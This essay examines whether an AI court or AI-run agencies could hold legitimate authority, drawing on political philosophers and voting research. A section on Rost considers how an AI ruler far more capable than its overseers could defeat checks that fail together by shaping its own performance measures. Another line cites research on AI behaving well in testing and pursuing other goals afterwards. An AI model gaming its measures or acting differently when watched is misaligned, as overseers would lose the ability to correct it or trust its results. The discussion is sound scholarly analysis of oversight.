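Premise 4 raises a problem because a good record alone cannot show whether a system weighs legal reasons or only imitates judges. Engineers could train a system only to predict what the human judges would rule. It might match all 1,000 rulings without considering whether the council had acted lawfully, and it would fail the dependence condition. This matters in practice because such a system may go badly wrong in a case unlike any the judges have decided. Language models can write out legal arguments before answering, which looks more like weighing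 reasons, but the written argument does not always reflect what produced the answer.

The independence condition in premise 3 protects decisions that people should make for themselves. Raz valued people's ability to be, in words Kirby quotes, "part creators of their own moral world". A matchmaking system might choose better spouses than people do, but that would not give it authority over whom they marry. It is less clear whether a town has a similar interest in setting its own aims. Erman and Furendal refuse to let AI set the aims of a political community, which could be read as a collective version of the condition. But the shopkeeper was outvoted, so she did not get to decide for herself, with or without AI. A defender of the collective version has to explain why sharing in a decision she opposed gives her some of the same good as making her own.

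### Whether people must be able to recognise the better judge

Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", but Kirby finds that Raz's work supports two incompatible positions on whether people must believe an authority is legitimate for it to have authority over them. If they must, people can obey and still rely on their own judgement, because each person judges whom to follow. But a government would then have no authority over citizens who mistakenly reject it, and Raz wanted governments to be able to promote a good life even among people with false beliefs about what a good life is. On the stricter reading, the AI court could bind only people with reliable grounds for thinking it better.

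Viehoff gives a reason to require something similar. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for people's own unreliability. It cannot do so if they are just as unreliable at identifying the expert. A simple calculation makes the point more exact. Let *p* be the share of cases the shopkeeper would get right on her own, *q* the share a truly better judge gets right, *w* the share an impostor gets right, and *r* the chance that she picks the better judge. Obeying the judge she picks improves her decisions only if

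*rq* + (1 − *r*)*w* > *p*

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on her own, the better judge is right 90% of the time, and an impostor is right 50% of the time. Deferring improves her accuracy only if she has more than a 50% chance of picking the better judge over the impostor. If the better judge were always right, she would still need more than a 40% chance, so an AI court cannot solve this problem just by becoming more accurate. Viehoff has a stricter requirement. He thinks people must be more reliable at identifying the authority than at judging the matter itself, usually by quite a bit. In this example, that is true if impostors are wrong nearly all the time, but not if they are right half the time. His requirement may therefore be too strict, but deferring still helps only if people can identify the authority reliably enough.

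Political authority also requires that most citizens have reason to follow the same expert. I can tell whether a shoemaker is good without being able to make shoes, because I can feel whether the shoes fit. But I have to use my own moral views to judge someone's record on moral questions. Viehoff therefore expects citizens with different values to identify different experts, none of whom would have authority over everybody. The language models that Engel and colleagues tested also disagreed on moral dilemmas, so citizens choosing among AI systems could split in the same way.

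People might instead follow an expert for some other reason, as children obey their parents without checking whether their parents are wise. For example, a town could adopt the rule "obey the court with the official seal". This works only while the seal goes to good judges, and people who want power have an incentive to get the seal without being good judges. Citizens who do not know why the rule was useful would not notice when it stopped being useful.

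Viehoff concludes that expertise normally cannot create a duty to obey a government. He allows it to count when citizens or institutions choose who should fill an office whose authority has another source. In the case of the two courts, this means that the human judges bind the shopkeeper because of their office, and the unauthorised AI court does not because it has only its skill. An AI system's skill would be a reason for parliament to appoint it to that office, but someone would still have to show that the office kept its authority when an AI system held it.

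### Being right and being boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the inference from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. But he argues that a justification for authority must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. These exclude crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule others, but include many mistaken ones. Even if the pope knew God's will, an atheist could reasonably reject laws that rested on Catholic doctrine.

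This requirement blocks "epistocracy", Estlund's name for rule by those who know best, because reasonable people can doubt that any proposed group of experts does know best. He then has to explain why democracy does any better. He argues that fairness cannot be the whole explanation, because a coin toss between two policies is also fair and nobody would accept it as a way to make laws. He thinks a democratic decision binds people partly because voting after open debate tends to produce better results than chance. In his theory, democracy need only be the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view.

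The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters decide independently and each is slightly more likely than not to choose correctly, the majority is nearly always right if there are enough voters. Estlund doesn't rely on this theorem to show that voters are collectively wise, because shared prejudices can make a whole electorate less accurate than a coin flip. He illustrates the theorem with 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, and calls the majority "almost certain" to be right. The actual chance is about 73%, and reaching 98% takes roughly 10,000 voters.

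Estlund's favourite comparison is with a jury trial. Even if a properly run trial convicts an innocent person, the jailer has no right to free him. The verdict is binding partly because trials are fairly accurate and people can see why. The human court in the thought experiment has this kind of authority. The AI court has the same record, but a reasonable person could still suspect that the company picked cases that made the system look good, or that it might soon change the system. In Estlund's view, the shopkeeper may reject the AI court's authority even if those suspicions are false.

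The political philosopher Jason Brennan replied that defenders of epistocracy need not commit the fallacy. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post, quotes him defining the fallacy as thinking that expertise is "sufficient reason for one person to hold power over others". Brennan's own argument starts from the claim that incompetent people should *not* have power over others. Under his competence principle, it is unjust to take away someone's life, liberty or property through a decision made incompetently or by an incompetent body. A defendant could object to a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can make the same complaint about an ignorant electorate.

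The competence principle disqualifies incompetent rulers but doesn't establish who has a right to rule. If a human court and an AI court would issue identical rulings, the principle gives no reason to prefer either. It also permits a competent human court even when an AI court would perform somewhat better.

Estlund's own account of why people must obey faces a further difficulty. He argues that a person can be under an authority without having agreed to it if refusing would have been wrong, which he calls normative consent. If I have helped you a great deal and now need help clearing my garage, you may be obliged to work under my direction whether or not you agree. He thinks people similarly have a duty to accept a public justice system because the lack of one would be a humanitarian disaster. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that if the duty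 comes from the need to solve a grave moral problem, people should have to accept whichever procedure solves it best, which may not be democratic. Estlund can still appeal to his acceptability requirement, but his case against the AI court then depends mostly on that requirement.

### Equal standing

Even if every reasonable person agreed that the AI court was the better judge, some philosophers would object that citizens should rule themselves as equals. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argued that people need to be able to *see* that society treats them as equals. Everyone is fallible and tends to understand their own interests better than other people's. A ruler who decides alone therefore treats his own judgement as superior to everyone else's. With an equal vote, people can see that their judgement counts as much as their neighbours'.

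In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny based the case for democracy on the objection to having a social superior. A servant still has a superior even if the master only ever orders what the servant would have chosen. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), Viehoff drew on relationships such as friendship, in which people try not to let differences in power settle their disagreements. Citizens can likewise keep such differences out of their dealings with each other by obeying fair democratic decisions.

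These arguments were written about rule by people, and some apply to AI better than others. If nobody controlled the AI court, the shopkeeper would have no human superior there, and the mayor would be as powerless before it as she was. That would weaken Kolodny's complaint. But Estlund's coin toss also makes people equally powerless, since nobody can influence the result. In the thought experiment, though, the company can presumably alter the system, so its engineers have a power over the shopkeeper that she does not have over them. Christiano's argument applies with or without such owners, since the shopkeeper's judgement is given no weight in either case.

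These philosophers need not insist that citizens vote on court rulings, since the human judges are not elected either. The judges are connected to equal citizens through the parliament that wrote the law and can change it. An AI court set up by that parliament could have the same connection. Equality is therefore a stronger objection to the court's lack of authorisation than to its being a machine.

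Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, reach a similar conclusion from early modern Protestant political thought. They argue that public power must come from the people through representative institutions, that communities must be able to refuse it, and that individuals may resist systems that impose moral beliefs on them. They also warn against mistaking compliance for authority. Meta changed how it handled data in Europe because breaking the rules was expensive (it was fined €1.2 billion in 2023), not because its managers admired European values. On this view, the AI court would not gain authority just because bailiffs routinely enforced its rulings and people routinely obeyed them.

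Raz's theory does not easily accommodate such claims. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* expresses doubt that any acceptable account of the right to rule can leave out the morality of procedures, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

Richard Arneson, a leading defender of the instrumentalist view of democracy, denied that people have any basic right to an equal say. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and he thought nobody was entitled to such power unless giving it to them led to morally better results. He would therefore choose between the courts by their expected long-run results, which could differ even though their past rulings are identical. An instrumentalist may well prefer the human court because higher judges can correct its mistakes, while nobody could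 stop the company from corrupting its AI court.

If the human court jailed twenty more innocent people a year than the AI court would, a defender of equal standing would have to tell them that their imprisonment was an acceptable result of preserving equal standing. But Arneson's position would favour a foreign government that ran a country slightly better than its own citizens could, which most people would regard as an injustice even if they benefited. Christiano limited the weight he gave to equality, holding that a democratic decision loses its authority if it violates basic rights.

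Equality can even be a reason both for and against overriding a vote. Estlund (2019) recalls the traditional puzzle of whether democracy is still required if voters would decide to end it. If an unauthorised AI court struck down such a vote, it would protect citizens' equal standing, but only by overriding a decision in which they had an equal say.

### Reasons the public can check

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that much criticism of automated decisions appeals to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophy. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) gives the criticism a firmer basis by arguing that new forms of power must generally meet standards of procedural legitimacy and proper authority. He holds that both standards depend on publicity, so reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine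 that the right body is using its power in the right way. He is concerned with explanations to the whole community, not only to the person who lost a case.

A court that relies on machine learning can fail this test in at least two ways. It may decide a case because it resembles past cases, for instance by fining the shopkeeper's driver because drivers of similar vans often break the rule, and not because of anything he did. Or its decision may rest on a good reason that nobody can recover from the millions of numbers inside the system. Human judges also have hunches they can't explain, but they must give written reasons that a higher court can test.

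If the AI court published judgments identical to the human court's, the shopkeeper could learn from either court's judgment why she lost. But the human judges' reasons commit them to treating similar cases alike, while the AI court's text may have no influence on its later rulings. Even if it did, the AI court would still have to meet Lazar's other requirement, because explaining why the shopkeeper lost does not explain what entitled the court to hear her case.

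An instrumentalist can answer that explanations are only a way to catch mistakes. Patients take medicines whose workings doctors don't fully understand, because trials have shown that they are effective. This comparison is persuasive where success has an agreed measure, such as survival, but judges often have to decide between interests that have no common measure. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that two common remedies for opacity, opening systems to inspection and telling people what would have changed the decision, can leave citizens dependent on AI experts and officials. She favours explanations that help the public scrutinise those who hold power.

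*The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the philosopher John Danaher, makes the best-known argument about AI and legitimacy. Danaher uses "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, to mean a system in which software organises the information behind public decisions and so limits what people can do, such as a tax office whose software chooses whom to audit. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if officials keep the formal power to overrule the software.

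Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. This is efficient, and workers understand the general idea, but they cannot find anything without the software. He thinks knowing the general idea is not enough when the state can coerce people, and that citizens must be able to examine the factors behind a decision.

Danaher does not recommend banning such systems, because they may catch more tax evaders and treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He considers four ways to keep the benefits and doubts that any would be enough alone:

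- Human review fails if reviewers can't understand the system, and if only experts can, it replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts.
- Drugs or implants that improved human thinking would help little against systems far beyond the normal human range.
- Recording what officials do gives citizens more data but not more understanding.
- Personal AI assistants could explain decisions, but people would depend on whoever designed the assistants.

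The last option looks more promising now than it did in 2016, since language models can explain a tax ruling in plain words and answer questions about it. But Danaher's worry about dependence still applies. He noted that strong chess players could make poor partners for a computer because they second-guessed it too often, which suggested that a successful partnership might require the human to defer. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner usually adds little.

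In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) thinks Danaher puts too much weight on opacity itself. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human governments apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics need new grounds for calling algocracy illegitimate.

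The demand for justification may have an older ground, which is that people enforce the rulings. Even if the AI court owes the shopkeeper nothing, the bailiff who seizes her van is a person and owes her a justification. If he can only say that the machine is usually right, she can reasonably ask who told him to enforce its rulings. Volkov's argument therefore moves the obligations to the people who build and enforce the system without removing them.

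### When the AI court gets better

Now suppose that new evidence, such as confessions and rediscovered documents, shows that each court got 100 of its 1,000 cases wrong. The company then improves the AI court until it gets 90 wrong, and eventually only one. The human court doesn't change, and still nobody has authorised the AI court.

| Position | Equal records | 90 errors against 100 | One error against 100 |
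|---|---|---|---|
| Raz's service conception | Whichever court people already follow | AI court, if the gain is worth the disruption of switching | AI court, for nearly everyone |
| Acceptability to all qualified views | Human court | Human court | AI court, but only where doubting it has become unreasonable |
| Equal standing | Human court | Human court | Human court, though citizens have a strong reason to authorise the AI court |
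| Public reasons | Human court | Human court | Human court, unless the public can check both the AI court's reasons and its authority |
| Brennan's competence principle | Either | Either | AI court, if the human judges now count as incompetent |
| Arneson's instrumentalism | Whichever is safer in the long run | Depends on the risk of abuse | AI court, unless the risk of abuse is large |

Arneson's position would accept the AI court early, but later than a simple count of errors would suggest. Human judges err separately, while someone who took control of the AI court could corrupt every ruling at once. If there were a 1% chance of that happening in a year with 1,000 cases, a court that normally made 90 errors would average about 99, losing nearly all of its advantage over the human judges' 100. A court that normally made one error would average about 11, which is still far fewer. These averages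 count deliberate persecution the same as an honest mistake, although it is much worse.

The implications of Brennan's principle depend on whether the standard of competence is fixed. A surgeon who lost as many patients today as a good surgeon did in 1950 would be incompetent, because better methods are now available. If the same is true of judges, a human court could lose its right to decide without changing.

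Estlund's position can fail on some questions and hold on others. No reasonable person doubts that a calculator multiplies better than a human, and people might one day trust an AI court just as much to determine whether a signature was forged. It is harder to imagine all reasonable people agreeing that the court knows best how to balance a shopkeeper's income against a child's safety.

For Lazar, improvement could make matters worse. If the system eliminates the last 99 errors by using patterns too complex for anyone to follow, the court becomes more accurate but harder to check. He would need to say how many wrongful convictions he would accept to keep the court understandable.

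Better results alone are least likely to overturn the equal standing position. But people who hold it must still care about the hundred people whom the human court wrongs. As the gap in results grows, citizens come under more pressure to authorise the AI court and give it appeals and limits like those of the human one. Until they do, the shopkeeper could treat its ruling like a doctor's diagnosis, as very good evidence that her case was weak but not as an order.

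## How the governed can tell that results are better

The shopkeeper could treat the AI court's ruling as good evidence only because confessions and rediscovered documents had shown how often each court ruled wrongly. Nobody has a count like that for a whole government. An institution can earn authority through its results only if people agree that the results are good, can see them, and can trace them to the institution. Each condition can fail even when the institution does its job well.

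### A budget that trades growth against equality

Suppose a finance ministry has to choose between two budgets for a country of five households, and everybody accepts its forecast of what each household will earn.

| Household | Now | Budget A | Budget B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| 3 | $40,000 | $41,000 | $43,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $54,000 | $51,000 |
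| 5 | $110,000 | $130,000 | $108,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $275,000 | $260,000 |

Budget A produces 10% growth and Budget B only 4%, but three of the five households earn more under B. A is better if every extra dollar counts equally, and B is better if a 10% raise is worth as much to a poor household as to a rich one. An AI system that predicted all these incomes perfectly would not settle which budget is better, because people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the budgets.

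Such disagreements also exist between countries. French participants in the experiment by Adserà and colleagues cared far more about equality than Americans did. The same budget could therefore strengthen a government's claim to rule in one country and weaken it in the other. A parliament could decide how much weight to give equality and leave an AI-run ministry to find the best budget given that weight. Voters could then judge the ministry by how well it followed parliament's instructions, but the instructions would still need a source of legitimacy other than results.

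### A flood wall that pays off in thirty years

Almost everyone agrees that avoiding floods is good. But a flood wall costs money now and may not stop a flood until decades later, when the people who built it have left office. Even then, residents see only a dry street, not the damage the wall prevented.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in 3,141 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The party did better where the government had spent more on relief after disasters, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on its vote.

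Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The margin of error in their regression gives a range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the spending probably paid for itself several times over. From 1985 to 2004, the government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

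*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports evidence that voters care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% said that the government should prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% said the opposite. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Survey respondents don't have to give anything up to favour prevention, but the paper also reports that local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures.

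A ballot measure tells voters about the spending directly. In a presidential election, they would have to find out for themselves that Washington had paid for a wall, and spending of under a dollar per person a year was easy to miss. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters did not reward prevention spending because they lacked this information. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, which would discourage legislators from publicizing their work on prevention.

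Even well-informed voters may fail to get the policy they want. In the mathematical model in Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), politicians know their own motives but voters do not. A voter who cannot tell a useful flood wall from a favour to a builder has some reason to be wary of both. In the model, fully rational voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates even though they are certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention.

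An AI-run institution might have more patience than a politician facing an election. It could also simulate the flood its wall had prevented and show people the result. But they would then rely on the institution's own estimate of its success.

### Who gets credit for a recovery

People can easily see a recovery, and nearly everyone welcomes it, but it is hard to know whether the government caused it. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels argue at length that voters often reward and punish governments for things those governments did not control. They defend this view in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018).

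The Great Depression is their most important case. American voters threw out the Republicans in 1932 and re-elected the Democrat Franklin Roosevelt by a landslide in 1936, which many historians have read as approval of his New Deal. But The Dish's *Throw 'Em Out* (2008) quotes an account of very different governments that also stayed in power. In the Canadian province of Alberta, voters replaced a socialist party with a right-leaning one founded by a radio preacher, the economy improved, and the new party kept office. The same account includes Nazi Germany, but the Nazis banned all other parties within months of taking office, so their long rule is little evidence of what voters wanted to reward.

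Caughey, Dougal and Schickler (2020), in *Policy and Performance in the New Deal Realignment*, checked the American part of the story against opinion polls from 1936 to 1952. They confirmed that, outside the South, Roosevelt gained more in states where incomes grew faster in the election year, but they found that policy mattered too. Among people who had voted the same way in 1932, those who backed Roosevelt in 1936 were 18 percentage points more likely than supporters of his Republican opponent to approve of the new old-age insurance. Some may have adopted their party's views after choosing the party. However, a state's support for New Deal policies around 1940 predicted its presidential votes 70 years later, which is hard to explain by a few years of income growth in the 1930s.

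The pattern is similar in more recent downturns. IPPR's *Elections in hard times* finds that voters mostly turned against whoever was in office after the 2008 financial crisis, with little sign of a general shift to the left or the right. Lindvall examined 27 democracies over 140 years and found that long downturns made a change in the government's ideology more likely whichever side was in power, while short ones favoured the right.

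A government that happens to be in office during a recovery may even gain lasting loyalty. Econlib's *Who Said It* (2010) quotes Achen and Bartels's finding that Depression voters became strongly attached to the parties that replaced the incumbents, if times improved. An AI-run economic agency that started work at the bottom of a recession could gain such loyalty without having caused the recovery.

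### Sharks, hurricanes and the case for the voter

Achen and Bartels's best-known evidence comes from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. They estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in his re-election bid that year by about three percentage points in the four beach counties that depended on tourism. If voters punish a president for shark attacks, they seem unlikely to judge his economic policy well.

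Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, tested this against all 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. They also compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state elections without an attack. They found a false "statistically significant" effect of sharks in 27% of these, whereas a sound method should find one in about 5%.

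Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that sharks usually matter. The 1916 attacks emptied three quarters of the hotel rooms on the shore in high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. They also pointed to their analysis of droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, in which voters punished the incumbent party most of the time. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), a later article on the same attacks, describes recent research on such "irrelevant events" as still divided. The New Jersey result looks too fragile to support much on its own, and the drought evidence is more relevant to ordinary politics.

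But voters who punish a government after a drought may be acting sensibly. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, give the example of a hurricane. A mayor can't prevent one, but the damage depends partly on whether she maintained the drains. Suppose two thirds of mayors are competent and voters think a challenger has only an even chance of being competent. Without a hurricane, voters learn nothing about their mayor and re-elect her. A hurricane exposes the incompetent third, who lose. A researcher would find that a third of mayors lose after a hurricane and none lose otherwise, even though every voter acted sensibly.

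Their model makes this more general. The result that voters see is

*g* = (*θ* − *ω*)^*k* + *ε*

where *θ* is the leader's quality, *ω* is the severity of the disaster, *ε* is luck, and *k* determines how quality and disaster interact. If *k* = 1, a disaster lowers every leader's results by the same amount. Voters can simply add that amount back, and the disaster should not affect the election. If *k* = ½, a disaster makes quality matter more. With a good leader at *θ* = 1.5 and a bad one at *θ* = 1, the gap between their expected results is about 0.22 in calm times and 0.71 in a disaster with *ω* = 1. If *k* is greater than 1, disasters hide quality instead. Nobody knows the right value of *k* in advance, so a swing against the government after a disaster does not by itself reveal whether voters are rational.

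This defence explains how voters could learn from a drought, but doesn't show that they do. It also implies that calm years may reveal little about a ruler, so ten good years under an AI-run institution would be weaker evidence if nothing had gone wrong that might have tested it.

### How rulers manage the figures

Rulers also influence the evidence by which people judge them, most crudely by falsifying it. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced officials responsible for the consumer price index. For years afterwards, official inflation was around 10% while private economists' estimates were often above 20%, and the government fined some of those who published these estimates. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina over its data. Argentines could compare the official inflation rate with prices in their local shops, but they had no similar way to check the national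 growth rate.

A ruler can also report accurate numbers but direct its efforts to where they will win the most support. Healy and Malhotra found that a county received about 1.8% more disaster relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party in the previous election. Caughey and colleagues cite evidence that growth in the 1930s depended partly on where New Deal money went, and that the money tended to go to electorally competitive states. Some of the recovery that voters rewarded may therefore have been real but produced by spending meant to win their votes.

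Achen (2012), in *When Is Myopic Retrospection Rational?*, notes that in nearly all studies only the last year or two of economic change seems to affect the vote. A government that knows this can put off painful measures until after an election. It can also choose what to count. The council that closed the shopping street could truthfully report fewer accidents there even if the traffic and accidents had moved one street over.

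Democracies reduce these problems by having someone other than the ruler, such as a statistics office, an auditor or a newspaper, measure the results. That protection depends on them understanding the ruler's actions well enough to check the results.

### When the ruler is far more capable than the ruled

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the governed may not be able to tell whether results are better. In Rost's view, theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, a condition he calls cognitive comparability. The assumption has always held, so nobody had to state it.

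Central banks show how oversight works when the gap in expertise is moderate. A bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators with a few economists on their staff can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint someone else. A weakness in one check leaves the others working. If an AI system far more capable than any human ran monetary policy, legislators could not follow its reasons, evaluate its answers to their questions or tell when to replace it. The checks would all fail together because each depends on legislators being able to assess the system's work independently.

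Three checks that each miss one bad decision in five will together miss fewer than one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but still one in five if they always miss the same decisions.

Rost generously assumes that the AI system tries to do its job, that its mandate is limited, and that humans have the formal power to suspend it and must renew its authority periodically. Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools for inspecting AI systems might fix, from incomprehensibility, in which people could see every step of the reasoning and still not follow it. Even measuring results, which seems to avoid both problems, may fail because a very capable ruler could anticipate and shape the measures, and might be the only one able to tell whether they still captured what people cared about.

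The argument is strong on how checks could fail together but weaker on when they would. Rost treats the gap as "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the ruler well enough to sustain the usual checks, so it is close to true by definition that the checks fail beyond that point. It remains unclear which AI systems would be beyond it, and on which subjects. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Some checks also need less understanding than others. For example, voters can dismiss a government after a bad decade without knowing what it did wrong.

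Rost considers the objection that a ruler beyond human understanding was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that any ruler beyond human understanding could meet them. He also acknowledges that he considers only a single AI system, and that several systems with different aims might check one another. But if their developers trained them in similar ways, the systems could share blind spots, and the checks would again fail together.

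### Trust where nobody can verify

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, predicts that people will trust AI systems most in matters too complex for them to verify, where trust is most dangerous. He calls this the "legitimacy paradox". According to Sahoo, an AI system that pursues a published objective looks more impartial than an official using personal judgement, and this appearance is most persuasive when people cannot check the decisions. He adds that a formal channel for objections can make the problem worse if other AI systems review the objections and almost none succeed, because people see the procedure and assume that it works.

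Sahoo asserts the paradox in a single paragraph, without evidence. His paper includes a mathematical model in which people's capacity to contest AI decisions shrinks by up to 8% a year as they delegate more, and by another 9% if they don't use that capacity. But the model has no variable for trust, so its simulations cannot show that trust rises as capacity falls.

A better argument for the same conclusion starts from the mistakes that people notice. Suppose one system gets 5% of its decisions wrong and people catch every error. Another gets 20% wrong, in a more complicated field where people catch one error in ten. People see errors in 5% of the first system's decisions and 2% of the second's, so the worse system has the better reputation. This can happen whenever people forget that some errors go unseen, even if they are not dazzled by technology.

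Whether people forget this probably varies. Chinese respondents prefer the distant central government to local officials, which fits the paradox, but Americans prefer local politicians. People also sometimes distrust an institution because they cannot see what it is doing. Sahoo identifies a real possibility but does not show that it holds generally.

### Doctors, aircraft and track records

The obvious reply to both papers is that people already trust many things they do not understand. Few passengers understand how a jet engine works, and few patients could check a surgeon's technique. They rely on track records, and it would be foolish to refuse a flight or an operation until they understood it.

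Track records work well in aviation because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, everyone learns of a crash within hours, and investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer look for the cause. Repeated cases, quick feedback and independent measurement let people judge results without understanding how anyone achieved them.

Repetition matters because it takes many decisions to show that disasters are rare. If an institution makes *n* independent decisions without a disaster, one can be 95% confident that the chance of disaster per decision is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a disaster. A system that controls traffic lights could make that many in a day, while a central bank that sets interest rates eight times a year would need about 375 years.

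Even with many cases and quick feedback, people can misjudge what caused a result. For centuries doctors bled patients with fevers and took credit when they recovered, although many would have recovered anyway. Governments take credit for economic recoveries in much the same way. Randomised trials solved this problem in medicine by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. A country could run a similar test by having an AI-run agency handle a random half of benefit claims, but it could not test a central bank this way, because a central bank's decisions affect the whole country.

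The Boeing 737 had a long safety record when two aircraft of the new MAX version crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators had left much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. The older aircraft's record was also a poor guide to a version with new flight-control software. Similarly, an AI developer that replaces its model has to earn at least part of its record again. Rost also cites research on the danger that an AI system might behave well during testing and pursue different goals afterwards.

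Government decisions differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Decision | Repeated cases | Quick feedback | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing traffic lights | Thousands a day | Days to months | Police and hospitals record injuries |
| Deciding benefit claims | Thousands a month | Weeks or months, on appeal | Tribunals can recheck a random sample |
| Setting interest rates | About eight a year | A year or two | A statistics office can measure inflation, but the cause is open to dispute |
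| Building flood defences | A few per decade | Often decades | Engineers have to estimate the damage avoided |
| Trading growth against equality | One budget a year | Several years | Statisticians can measure both, but not which mix is better |

Rost reaches a compatible conclusion, suggesting that the difficulty of understanding a superintelligent system is a reason to restrict it to areas where people can assess outcomes. He also explains that the restriction might not last, because legislators who see the system do well in its first area have good reason to give it another, and each extension may be democratic. A city whose AI system had cut road deaths could, because of that success, let it plan flood defences and then write the budget, even though cutting road deaths is almost no evidence that it would do either well.

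## How people judge AI decision-makers when performance and procedure vary

A city that wants its AI system to write the budget also has to consider how residents would react. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment on a similar proposal. In April 2019 they gave 572 members of a German online panel a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget, with the same pie chart of the result for everyone. The text ended in one of three ways. Some read that EU politicians decide the budget, as they do now. Others read about a possible future in which an AI system decided it alone, and the rest read about one in which the system proposed a budget for politicians to pass.

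AI alone was rated worst. On five-point scales, it scored about half a point below the politicians on input legitimacy, which the researchers measured by asking whether citizens could take part in the decision and influence it. It scored about a third of a point below them on whether the process was fair and appropriate, and on whether respondents accepted the budget. The hybrid matched the politicians on process and results and scored lower only on input, where the politicians themselves averaged just 1.9 out of 5.

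Starke and Lünich found that respondents thought a budget was less likely to achieve the EU's goals when it came from an AI system than when the same budget came from politicians (3.15 against 3.37). They had expected the opposite, because earlier studies had found that people thought algorithms distributed things more fairly. Esaiasson and colleagues had found that people's view of a procedure depends partly on whether they like the outcome, but here people thought less of an outcome because of who had produced it. An AI-run institution may therefore get less credit for a good decision than an elected body would for the same one.

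The experiment gave no information about how well the AI system or the politicians had performed, so respondents had to guess. They were unpaid volunteers, most had a university education, and in 2019 few could have used a capable chatbot.

Later research has mostly found the same preference for AI that assists people over AI that replaces them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, 21 of them on public administration, and reports that people tend to support AI where it adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. Attitudes also respond to evidence of success. In *Artificial fairness?*, people who had read about an apparently successful use of a police algorithm were more likely to support the police using it.

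### How much better an algorithm has to be

To find out how much performance matters, researchers have to vary it separately from the type of decision-maker. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, did this with 9,030 American adults in 2022. About half considered who should decide whether defendants stay in jail until trial, and the rest considered who should approve bank loans. Each respondent chose ten times between two decision-makers. Some compared two humans or two algorithms, and others compared a human with an algorithm every time.

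In the crime version, each decision-maker came with three error rates: the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the shares of low-risk white and low-risk minority defendants whom the decision-maker wrongly kept in jail. A computer drew each rate at random between 10% and 50%, so human judges and algorithms had equally good records on average.

Respondents still chose the human judge over the algorithm, by roughly 54% to 46%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. For loans the gap was 4.3 points. They also rated the humans' performance more highly, although it was no better. Bansak and Paulson estimate that an algorithm could offset the preference for human judges if its decisions led to a crime rate 8 points lower. That is a large improvement, but a system that clearly outperformed judges could achieve it.

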